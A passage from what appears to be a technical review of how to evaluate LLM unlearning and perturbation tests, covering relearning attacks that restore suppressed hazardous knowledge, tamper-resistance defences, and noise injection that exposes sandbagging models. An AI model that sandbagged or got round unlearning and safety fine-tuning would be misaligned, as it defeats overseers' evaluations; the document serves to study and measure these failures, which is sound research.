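When an unlearned model regains its knowledge after fine-tuning, the knowledge may still have been in the weights, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. Evaluators can tell which happened by testing the model on facts missing from the fine-tuning data, or by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge. Results from both controls indicate that current methods mostly suppress knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers have also proposed several measures to predict recovery without fine-tuning, but none is reliable enough yet to replace fine-tuning tests.

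### Testing facts that the training data leave out

Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a developer unlearns this fact. If the true year had been 1949, the original weights would have been slightly different. By the definition of Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, removal is complete only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same in either case, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

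I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, or how much one of them reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining.

1. Collect facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. Unlearn all five groups.
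3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth.

The fine-tuning data contain neither the tested facts nor any hint of them, so accuracy well above chance must come from knowledge still in the weights. The recovery rate is

(accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

Retraining the original as well allows for the benefit of practising the question format.

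Deeb and Roger applied this to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other subjects to 25%, most of the knowledge about the years of historical events was still recoverable.

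The recovery rate can overstate how much knowledge was recovered, because random guessing scores 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a model that answers at random has a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of about 70%, and a margin over guessing that is 83% of the original's.

Deeb and Roger got different results when they fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays of invented people and then unlearned those birthdays. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods, which is close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Many unlearning studies use facts added by fine-tuning, such as those about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, so they may overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes pretrained knowledge.

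The researchers also used the birthdays to check the method in two ways. First, they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2%, so the training groups taught it little or nothing about the test group. Second, they tested a model in which they had made sure the knowledge was hidden. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held every date. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

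The test could still miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because recovering some facts might not restore the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

### Comparing speed with a model that never knew

When evaluators can't divide knowledge into independent facts, they can compare relearning speeds. *Distance Is Not Enough* gives the same fine-tuning to unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and to a reference version trained without TOFU's forget set. The fine-tuning data include the forgotten answers. The table shows extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word when given the beginning. Forget-retain pruning (FRP), the paper's own method, sets the weights that matter mainly for the forget set to zero.

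| Passes over the data | Reference model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model seemed to have less of the knowledge than the reference model, but one pass over the data showed that it had kept most of the knowledge. The NPO and FRP models recovered much more slowly, though still faster than the reference model learned. By the tenth pass, the reference model had also learned a good deal from the data.

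The result also depends on the learning rate. After one pass at a rate of 0.000005, RMU scored 0.047 and the reference scored 0.062. At 0.00002, the scores were 0.611 and 0.103. At 0.0001, the training damaged every model, and the scores were 0.134 and 0.109. An evaluator who tried only the lowest or the highest rate could have concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge.

A model can imitate the reference model's answers almost exactly and still retain the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's word probabilities on texts in both languages, until the two hardly differed. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A new model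 with random initial weights, trained to copy the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence of removal than fast relearning is of suppression, because some methods, such as RepNoise, are designed to obstruct fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths on a RepNoise model, its accuracy on the held-out facts rose as high as that of the original model after fine-tuning.

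### Does the distance moved predict recovery?

Relearning tests take time, especially when there are many settings to try, so a measure that needed only the finished weights would be useful. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) proposed that knowledge is harder to recover the further unlearning moves the weights from their original values. *Distance Is Not Enough* tests this with a control that adds random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without trying to unlearn anything. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions before and after fine-tuning on retain data.

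| Version | Distance moved | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 58.3% → 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 26 | 47.9% → 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.004 | 404 | 56.2% → 53.5% | 74.0% |
| FRP | 443 | 42.9% → 41.7% | 66.8% |

The noise moved the weights almost as far as FRP did. Accuracy didn't rise during the fine-tuning because the noisy model had kept nearly all its knowledge, so there was almost nothing to recover. Either measure, weight distance or accuracy gain, would therefore make the model look robustly unlearned. Even FRP left accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing, and it lowered the MMLU score by 12 points.

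The paper's alternative is the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), which measures where the changes are instead of how large they are. Each weight W multiplies one input. If x_f is the typical strength of that input on the forget set and x_r its strength on the retain set, the weight's importance to each is

F = |W| × x_f / x_r and R = |W| × x_r / x_f.

With D as the list of squared weight changes,

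FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The cosine is 1 when two lists are in the same proportions and 0 when they don't overlap. For example, suppose two weights have size 1. The first weight's input is twice as strong on the forget set as on the retain set, and the second's is twice as strong on the retain set, so F is (2, 0.5) and R is (0.5, 2). An edit that changes only the first weight has a cosine of 0.97 with F and 0.24 with R, so the gap is 0.73. Noise that changes both weights equally has a gap of zero. On Qwen, the gap was 0.092 for FRP and 0.004 for the noise.

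The gap should predict recovery because fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to its input. Training on retain data barely changes a weight whose input is active only on the forget set, so an edit to that weight should survive. The argument is weaker when the fine-tuning data include the forget set, because that data activates those inputs.

Across 30 unlearned versions of two Llama models, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.78 between the gap and the amount of recovery, compared with −0.36 for distance. A value of −1 would mean that a larger gap always went with less recovery. To check that the result didn't depend on FRP, the paper also gives correlations without it, −0.85 for the smaller model and −0.71 for the larger. However, recalculating these from the scores in its appendix gives only about −0.3 for each model, although the same scores reproduce the reported correlations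 for distance. Most unlearning methods change nearly every weight slightly and have gaps close to zero, and the gap doesn't predict well which of these methods allow more recovery. In the smaller model, for example, RMU had a larger average gap than NPO but recovered three times as much. The evidence supports using the gap to separate selective edits from diffuse ones, but not using it to choose among ordinary unlearning methods.

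### Activation patching and the depth of unlearning

Activation patching copies one layer's activations from one run into another and lets the later layers finish the computation. If the final answer changes, the copied activations matter to it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses this to check for hidden knowledge. The method requires a full model that has the knowledge, a reference model trained without it, and the unlearned model.

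1. Give the full model a question with its answer, and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. Replace the activations at one layer with the reference model's activations for the same text. Call the resulting fall in log-probability a. If a is above 0.05, the layer carries knowledge that the reference model lacks.
3. Repeat with the unlearned model's activations, and call the fall b.
4. Calculate b / a, limited to the range from 0 to 1. This is the share of the knowledge erased at that layer.

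The unlearning depth score is the average of these shares, weighted by a, over the layers that carry the knowledge. It is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if the unlearned model is like the reference.

In one example, an unlearned model had learned to say "I don't know" when asked which genre an invented author wrote in. At layer 13, a was 1.30 and b was 0.30, so only 23% of the knowledge was gone, and the overall score was 0.21. The logit lens, an older method that converts each layer's activations directly into word probabilities, gave 0.80 for the same example, which would suggest that most of the knowledge was gone. But the later layers of the full model could still use activations that the logit lens could not decode.

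Lee, Kim and Jo compared 20 measures on versions of Llama-3.2-1B trained with and without TOFU's forget set. Theirs was the best at telling the two groups apart, ranking a random pair correctly 97% of the time. They also tested its stability on unlearned models. For quantization they used

1 − |m′ − m| / (m′ + m),

where m is the measured amount of remaining knowledge before rounding and m′ the amount afterwards. A change from 0.50 to 0.53 would give 0.97, and the average for 4-bit rounding was 0.968. For relearning, they compared the change in the unlearned model's score with the change in the reference model's score after one pass of the same training. The average was 0.900, where 1 would mean identical changes.

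They suggest that evaluators could use the depth score in place of repeated quantization and relearning tests, but the evidence isn't sufficient. A score that stays stable under light retraining doesn't show that longer retraining would fail to restore the knowledge. The stability tests also used a small model and facts added by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

The depth scores also don't match direct tests of relearning. The RMU version that Lee, Kim and Jo selected scored 0.67 for depth and the NPO version 0.62, but in *Distance Is Not Enough* RMU recovered far more than NPO on the same benchmark and size of model. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different versions. The mismatch may arise because RMU scrambles the activations at a chosen layer. Copying them into the full model would lower its score for the right answer, even if the unlearned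 model's other layers still held the knowledge.

An evaluator without a reference model can skip step 2 and average b over all layers. This ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as the full method, although the result no longer has a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

### Measures of reversibility

A model that fails every question may be permanently damaged or almost intact. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by whether brief retraining reverses it and whether it also damages other knowledge. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that doesn't damage other knowledge.

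Xu and colleagues compare activations before and after unlearning for signs that it can be reversed. They use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, then measure the angle between the main directions before and after, and how far the average activation has shifted. They also use Fisher information, which measures sensitivity to weight changes, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of the activations. Their summary figure, the mean PCA distance, averages the shift over all layers.

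The table shows Yi-6B after 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent at three learning rates. Relearning used the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Retain-set accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Mean PCA distance, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
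| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133 → 105 |

Accuracy collapsed in all three cases, but the PCA distance was more than ten times larger in the one that relearning couldn't reverse. The distance was therefore a useful warning sign before any retraining. But that model had lost all its capabilities, so the large distance indicated general damage to the model rather than successful removal.

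Removed knowledge is harder to tell from suppressed knowledge when the model still works. Xu and colleagues found one apparent example of irreversible forgetting without wider damage, using a method that changes only selected weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after relearning, while retain-set accuracy fell to 55.9%. However, the relearning used half of the retain set and none of the forget set, whereas a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. The PCA distance for this model was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 for one of the fully reversible models above. The methods and relearning data differed, but it is hard to see what PCA distance an evaluator could use as a threshold between removal and suppression.

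Lee, Kim and Jo also found that CKA and Fisher information detect knowledge poorly. The two measures correctly ranked models with and without the forget set only 65% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lee, Kim and Jo compared each model with a reference that lacked the knowledge, whereas Xu and colleagues compared theirs with the original model, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Unlearning can evidently rearrange a model's activations without removing much from them.

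### Sharpness-aware unlearning

If relearning works because a small weight change undoes the forgetting, developers can train against such changes. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models generalise. The training solves

minimise over θ [ maximum of L_forget(θ + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, plus α × L_retain(θ) ].

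The inner maximization finds the weight change δ, with norm at most ρ, that restores the most forgotten knowledge. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model still fails on the forget set after that change. Latent adversarial training has the same form but perturbs activations instead of weights.

Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction in which L_forget rises fastest. To a first approximation, the result is

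L_forget(θ) + ρ × ‖gradient of L_forget‖.

Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 0.20, but the gradient has length 1 at the first and 10 at the second. With ρ = 0.01, their adjusted losses are 0.21 and 0.30, so training favors the first. The model ends up in a flat region, where the first small steps toward reversing the unlearning achieve little.

Fan and colleagues tested the idea on Zephyr-7B, with hazardous biology as the knowledge to be removed. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where lower is better. The middle column shows results for a variant that averages the loss over random weight noise instead of looking for the worst-case weight change.

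| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with random noise | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, 1 pass | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 20 texts, 3 passes | 63% | 58% | 41% |
| 40 texts, 1 pass | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 texts, 1 pass | 63% | 59% | 55% |

SAM helped in every case and lowered MMLU accuracy only from 44% to 42%. Its advantage over plain NPO grew when the attacker repeated the same 20 texts, but shrank from 13 points to 8 when the attacker had 60 texts instead of 20. Random noise gave less protection in most cases, as one would expect from how random directions differ from worst-case ones.

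The protected region is also small. Fan and colleagues set its radius, ρ, to 0.01, because 0.001 gave little benefit and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. Chen and colleagues found that a short run of harmful fine-tuning on a different model moved the weights about seven times that far, so relearning can probably leave the region quite soon.

A later comparison by Lee, Foote and colleagues supports this. They tested SAM on their language and arithmetic models after 40 and 500 steps of relearning. Like RepNoise, SAM had lost much of its effect by 500 steps.

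### Models that never learned the material

Models that never learned the knowledge provide a baseline for how much retraining it takes to teach knowledge that is truly absent. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove texts related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the data for the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

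The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards added after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model, so a determined developer might still be able to teach the models the subject.

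Comparing unlearned models with models trained on filtered data is slightly unfair to unlearning, because a broad filter also removes harmless background material. An unlearned model that still understands biology might relearn the hazardous facts faster than a filtered model, even if unlearning removed them completely. But this background knowledge can hardly explain why some unlearned models recover the facts within a few training steps, or why training on unrelated text can restore them.

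Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights is not complete protection either, because the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Representation rerouting helped against this, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

Filtering requires a developer to know before training what to leave out. Lee, Foote and colleagues instead start from a finished model. They apply an ordinary unlearning method to it, then train a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The copy learns the wanted behaviour, but most of the suppressed knowledge doesn't transfer because it hardly appears in the outputs. In some tests, the copies relearned the material over 500 steps almost as slowly as models trained on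 filtered data.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They replace its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. They then train the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. Larger values of α gave more resistance to relearning but required more repair. In the small language and arithmetic models, the strongest settings matched the robustness of training on filtered data with 60–80% of the computing power. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and simply shrinking the weights could also work.

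These results suggest that to remove knowledge from a finished model's weights, a developer may have to disrupt so much of the model that it needs substantial retraining in everything else. Two editing methods apparently did remove most of the birthdays a model had recently learned in Deeb and Roger's experiments, but knowledge from pretraining has been much harder to remove.

The evidence for damage and repair is weaker on a realistic model. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied a mild version to Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and no noise. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 5%, and some other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. The researchers attribute the weaker result to too little repair, since they retrained the model on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on.

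## How strong should a perturbation be?

A perturbation has to be strong enough to disturb the behaviour under test, but not so strong that it wrecks the model's general ability. Researchers have no common unit for strength and report it as a noise scale, a length, a percentage, a number of training steps or a number of bits. The same figure can have little effect in one experiment and ruin the model in another.

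### Small numbers can hide large changes

Noise with σ = 0.002 sounds slight. For *Distance Is Not Enough*, researchers added it to all the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, about 10.2 billion in total, which gave a perturbation length of

0.002 × √10,200,000,000 ≈ 202.

Doubling σ to 0.004 doubled the perturbation's length to 404, which still left the model's knowledge of cybersecurity almost intact. The length grows with the square root of the number of weights, so applying the same σ to a hundred times as many weights makes it ten times as long.

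Noise that sounds small can also be large relative to a model's embeddings, the lists of several thousand numbers that represent each input token. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) added noise with σ = 0.1 to these numbers to detect false answers that a model gives confidently. The numbers in a Llama-3-8B embedding are typically about 0.007 in magnitude, so the noise vector was 14 times as long as the embedding. It was 8 times as long in Llama-2-7B and 47 times in Mistral-7B.

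Detection still worked with σ = 1, when the noise in Llama-3-8B must have been about 140 times as long as the embedding. Liew and colleagues conclude that the difference between facts and confident errors is a large-scale feature of the model. But the argument for their method relies on an approximation for small disturbances, and there is a simpler explanation. Their score multiplies the length of the undisturbed gradient by a measure of how far noise turns it. If the noise wipes out every question, it probably turns all the gradients by similar amounts, so the score mostly reflects their original lengths, which don't depend on the noise. They also report that performance varies by less than 2% across noise scales, but on one set of questions for Llama-2-7B it ranged from 0.69 to 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

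### Six scales for noise

In the formulas below, z is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and d and v are directions the evaluator has chosen or drawn at random.

| Scale | Changed weights or activations | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | w + σz | Typical change to each weight |
| Proportional | w × (1 + σz) | Typical change as a share of each weight |
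| Layer-normalised | θᵢ + α‖θᵢ‖ × dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖ | Length of the change as a share of each layer's length |
| Activation-relative | h + r‖h‖ × v/‖v‖ | Length of the change as a share of the activation's length |
| Equal length | θ + D × d/‖d‖ | Total length of the change |
| Architecture-aware | θₚ + (R/sₚ) × Zₚ/‖Zₚ‖ₚ | Size of the change by a measure suited to each part of the model |

Absolute noise is the simplest option and uses the same standard deviation σ for every layer. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* uses this scale. Its weakness is that it changes layers with small weights proportionally more. With σ = 0.002, a layer whose weights are typically 0.01 in size changes by 20% of its norm, while a layer whose weights are typically 0.04 changes by 5%.

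Proportional noise avoids this, but its σ is on a different scale. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used values from 1.1 to 2.0 on LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, while Tice and colleagues stopped at 0.01. At σ = 1.1, about 18% of the affected weights change sign. Even so, the mildest settings reduced the share of correctly named pictures by only 5–10 percentage points, probably because they changed only some of the units in a single layer. Proportional noise also never changes a weight of zero, so researchers can't use it to test the effect of restoring a pruned connection.

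The safety landscapes of Peng and colleagues use the layer-normalised scale. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that scales noise relative to a network's weights before training instead of its current ones. Developers commonly start a layer with random weights whose standard deviation is √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs, which gives 0.022 for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 0.012 for one with 14,336. Kwok and colleagues give their noise the same proportions across layers, then fix its total length. The reference point stays the same throughout training, so they can compare a network's stability at different stages. They leave out biases and normalisation weights, which start at constant values and so have no initial spread to copy.

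One study perturbed one of two identical copies of a network and then trained both in the same way. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, but later it took a much larger change. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though this varied by task. A perturbation that looks harmless on a finished model could therefore matter more if someone applies it before further training.

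For activations, the natural reference is the activation itself. Gu and colleagues in effect set r = 1 by matching the mean and spread of their noise to those of the activation. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steered three reasoning models towards safer answers by adding a vector once, near the start of the reasoning. They multiplied the vector by 1 for the first model, 8 for the second and 12 for the third. The vectors and activations also differed in length, so the multipliers alone don't give the relative strength of the push. For the second and third models, the researchers capped the length of the added vector at 55% of the average length of the activations.

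Giving perturbations equal length is useful for comparing directions, as Chen and colleagues did with random noise and fine-tuning. But length counts every weight equally, and two changes of equal length can have very different effects. The most a perturbation can alter a matrix's output for an input of length 1 is called the perturbation's spectral norm. Suppose we add noise with σ = 0.002 to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The noise has a length of 8.2, but it is spread over so many directions that its spectral norm is only about 0.26. A change of the same length that acts on just one direction of the input has a spectral norm of 8.2, which is 32 times as large.

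*Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) measures a weight matrix by its spectral norm, an embedding table by its longest row, and a vector of weights by its largest entry. It then divides an overall allowance, R, among the parts of the model according to the model's architecture, and adjusts each share by up to a factor of two for that part's sensitivity to perturbation.

They tested this scale on Gan and Isola's method of voting among the best of many random perturbations. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, 25 perturbations on the new scale did better than 300 on the ordinary one, and on Countdown, a number puzzle, 100 did better than 300. When they kept the rest of the method but measured matrices by ordinary length, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. The scale therefore affects what a random search finds, at least for problem-solving, but nobody has shown that it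 gives a better test of refusal.

For a first test of refusal, layer-normalised noise is a sensible default because it treats large and small layers evenly and is easy to calculate. It is also easy to convert to the absolute scale. If a layer's weights have a root-mean-square size of w, then α ≈ σ/w. If an evaluator reports σ, w and the number of weights changed, readers can calculate the relative strength and the length of the perturbation.

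### Adding noise through LoRA matrices

Tice and colleagues added noise directly to the weights in some experiments. In others, including those on Mistral Large and the password-locked models, they added it to LoRA matrices, which standard software can run faster. This method requires rescaling the noise, because the weights change by the product of two random matrices.

Call the matrices B and A, let r be their width, or rank, and let every entry have a standard deviation of s. Each entry of the product is a sum of r terms,

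b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ.

Each term has a variance of s² × s² = s⁴. The sum has a variance of rs⁴, and so a standard deviation of √r × s². To match direct noise of scale σ, we set √r × s² = σ, which gives

s = √σ / r^(1/4).

The paper prints s = r^(1/4) × √σ, which multiplies by r^(1/4) instead of dividing by it. The table compares the two formulas for a target of σ = 0.001.

| Rank | s from the derivation | s from the printed formula | Noise the printed formula produces |
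|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| 64 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.064 |

Taken literally, the printed formula makes the noise r times too strong, or eight times at the rank of 8 that Tice and colleagues used. In Appendix E, they get the same variance, rs⁴, but then set it equal to r²σ² instead of σ². They present the extra r² as a postulate about the influence of rank and do not derive it.

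The experiments may still be sound. LoRA software usually multiplies the product by a scaling factor. The appendix doesn't mention one, but a factor of 1/r would cancel the discrepancy exactly. Tice and colleagues also compared the two kinds of noise on Llama-3-8B, using the printed formula, and the results overlapped substantially, which would be surprising if one kind were eight times as strong. Anyone who repeats the method can check the actual strength of the noise by measuring the standard deviation of the final change to the weights.

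Even with the right conversion, LoRA noise and direct noise differ. Their average effect on a typical input is the same, but LoRA noise of rank 8 acts through only eight directions in each matrix. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the largest possible effect of LoRA noise is about 11 times that of direct noise with the same σ. Results with LoRA noise are therefore likely to vary more between draws, so an evaluator should take more of them.

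### Training steps and bits

In a fine-tuning run, which has no noise scale, the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the weights can move. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less. Fifty steps at a rate of 0.00001 therefore move each weight by at most about 0.0005. If every weight in a model with 8 billion weights moved that far, the total change would have a length of about 45. Real runs usually move the weights much less because many of the steps cancel out.

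The number of training steps means little by itself. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 have the same limit on how far the weights can move as ten steps at 0.0001. The amount of data varies too, since 100 steps use 400 examples if each step takes 4, and 6,400 if each takes 64. A useful report gives the learning rate, the number of steps, the number of different examples, which weights were free to change, and how far they actually moved.

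This ambiguity may help explain why developers of defences claim much greater robustness than other researchers find. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers that introduce defences against tampering often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When outside teams attack the defended models, the best defences last only several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 steps for models trained on filtered data is also their own measurement.

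A developer can overestimate a defence in good faith. Testing it with one learning rate and one dataset shows only that attacks with those settings fail, and the developer may have tuned the defence against the same settings. An outside attacker can keep looking for settings that work. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They point out that unreliable tests of tamper resistance have already led to conclusions that others later overturned.

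Rounding can be converted to an approximate noise scale. If the permitted values are Δ apart, the rounding error lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. When errors are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is

Δ / √12 ≈ 0.29Δ.

Removing one bit doubles Δ, and so doubles the error. For weights between −0.4 and 0.4, the equivalent σ is about 0.0009 at 8 bits and 0.014 at 4 bits.

The 4-bit figure is higher than the σ of 0.01 at which Tice and colleagues' models became incoherent, yet many 4-bit models work well, partly because practical methods often give each small group of weights its own set of permitted values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the spacing at 4 bits is 0.01 and the equivalent σ is only 0.003. The number of bits therefore doesn't fully describe the perturbation without the group size. Ordinary rounding gives the same result every time, so an evaluator can't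 repeat it to see how much the outcome varies.

### When to stop

One rule is to increase the noise until the model's output becomes incoherent. Tice and colleagues set their upper limit of 0.01 this way, and chose the spacing between noise scales by trial and error in smaller experiments. They used a narrower range, up to 0.001, for the password-locked Mistral model. The rule suits tests for hidden ability, because the evaluator doesn't know where performance will peak and an incoherent model is unlikely to solve a mathematics problem by accident. It works badly for tests of refusal that look for refusal phrases, since they count gibberish as compliance. "Incoherent" also has no agreed definition, so two evaluators could stop at different points.

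A second rule is to choose the strength on data separate from the final test, so that an evaluator can't pick whichever strength gives the most striking result. Zhang and colleagues did this for two of their three reasoning models. They chose the multiplier that most reduced the likelihood of unsafe text relative to safe text while raising the loss on safe text by no more than 2.5%, and they fixed it before looking at the results of the final safety tests. The calibration texts weren't entirely independent, because they had also helped set the starting direction of the steering vector. Yoshihara and Hamade chose their overall noise strength on Countdown and used it unchanged on other tasks. A strength that suits one task may not suit another, and Yoshihara and Hamade's method failed to beat ordinary noise on ROCStories, a test of common sense.

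When the concern is misuse, the most useful rule is a utility budget. Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit admits a tampered model only if

(MMLU-Pro score after tampering) ≥ 0.9 × (score before tampering).

The limit is relative. A model that starts at 59% must keep at least 53.1%, and one that starts at 45% must keep 40.5%.

The results for Qwen3-8B show why the limit matters. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and selected the full fine-tuning run with the highest harmfulness score, the model's accuracy fell from 59% before tampering to 18%, not far above guessing. Its high harmfulness score is therefore poor evidence of danger, because such a model may agree to a dangerous request but is much less likely to give competent help.

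The 10% limit is still a judgement. When Hossain and colleagues raised it to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. They acknowledge that a real attacker may not need to preserve general ability. Someone who wants help with one narrow task might accept a model that has lost its knowledge of history and law. Reporting results at two or three limits would show how much they depend on the limit chosen.

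The measurement is also less precise than the limit suggests. Hossain and colleagues used a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing time. For a score of 59%, the standard error from sampling is about 2 percentage points, and the limit allows a fall of 5.9 points. For the TAR model, which began at 18%, the standard error is 1.6 points and the limit allows a fall of only 1.8, so a tampered version could easily pass or fail by chance. Using the same questions before and after tampering reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

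An MMLU-Pro score alone can't show whether a perturbed model has kept its other abilities. When the score fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. This supports excluding models that fail the MMLU-Pro test, but it doesn't show how often a badly damaged model would pass the test despite losing one of the other abilities.

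### How many random draws?

The number of noise draws needed depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate an average or detect a rare failure. An average stabilizes fairly quickly, because its standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Detecting rare failures takes many more draws. If five noisy models all keep refusing, the true share of noise draws that break refusal could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If 50 noisy models all keep refusing, the upper limit falls to 5.8%.

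Tice and colleagues found that extra draws of noise can make sandbagging easier to detect, depending on how the evaluator uses the results. A single sweep through the noise scales had an 82% chance of raising a sandbagging model's score by more than the largest rise they had seen in the honest version. That chance was 58% on GSM8K and 96% on AI2's science questions. Their decision-tree classifier labeled 84.6% of cases correctly with one sweep per model, 90.3% with two, and 96.1% with five. A simpler linear classifier stayed between 87% and 88% regardless of the number of sweeps.

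Yang and colleagues used 50 random draws of noise for each setting, about 37 million attempts at naming a picture in all. To check that 50 was enough, they split the draws in half and compared the error rates for each picture. The correlation between the halves was above 0.998, so more draws would hardly have changed the averages. This check does not measure the effect of the most damaging draw. *Distance Is Not Enough* used a single random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values, for its noise control. One seed is enough to show that a long perturbation can leave knowledge in place, but not to estimate how often it will.

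The worst result tends to become more extreme with every extra draw, as does the best score in a sandbagging test. If results follow a bell curve, the worst of 5 draws is on average 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, and the worst of 100 is 2.5 away. A "worst case" from 100 draws is therefore not comparable with one from 5, even for the same model.

The average result is the better guide to accidental damage, since nobody is choosing the noise, but the worst case matters more when an attacker can try many changes and keep the most harmful one. Hossain and colleagues report the most harmful result across all attacks and the average over the malicious ones, which gives some idea of how hard an attacker would have to search.

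A full curve shows things that neither figure can. Suppose two hypothetical models refuse the following shares of harmful requests.

| Noise scale | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.002 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.003 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.004 | 40% | 60% |

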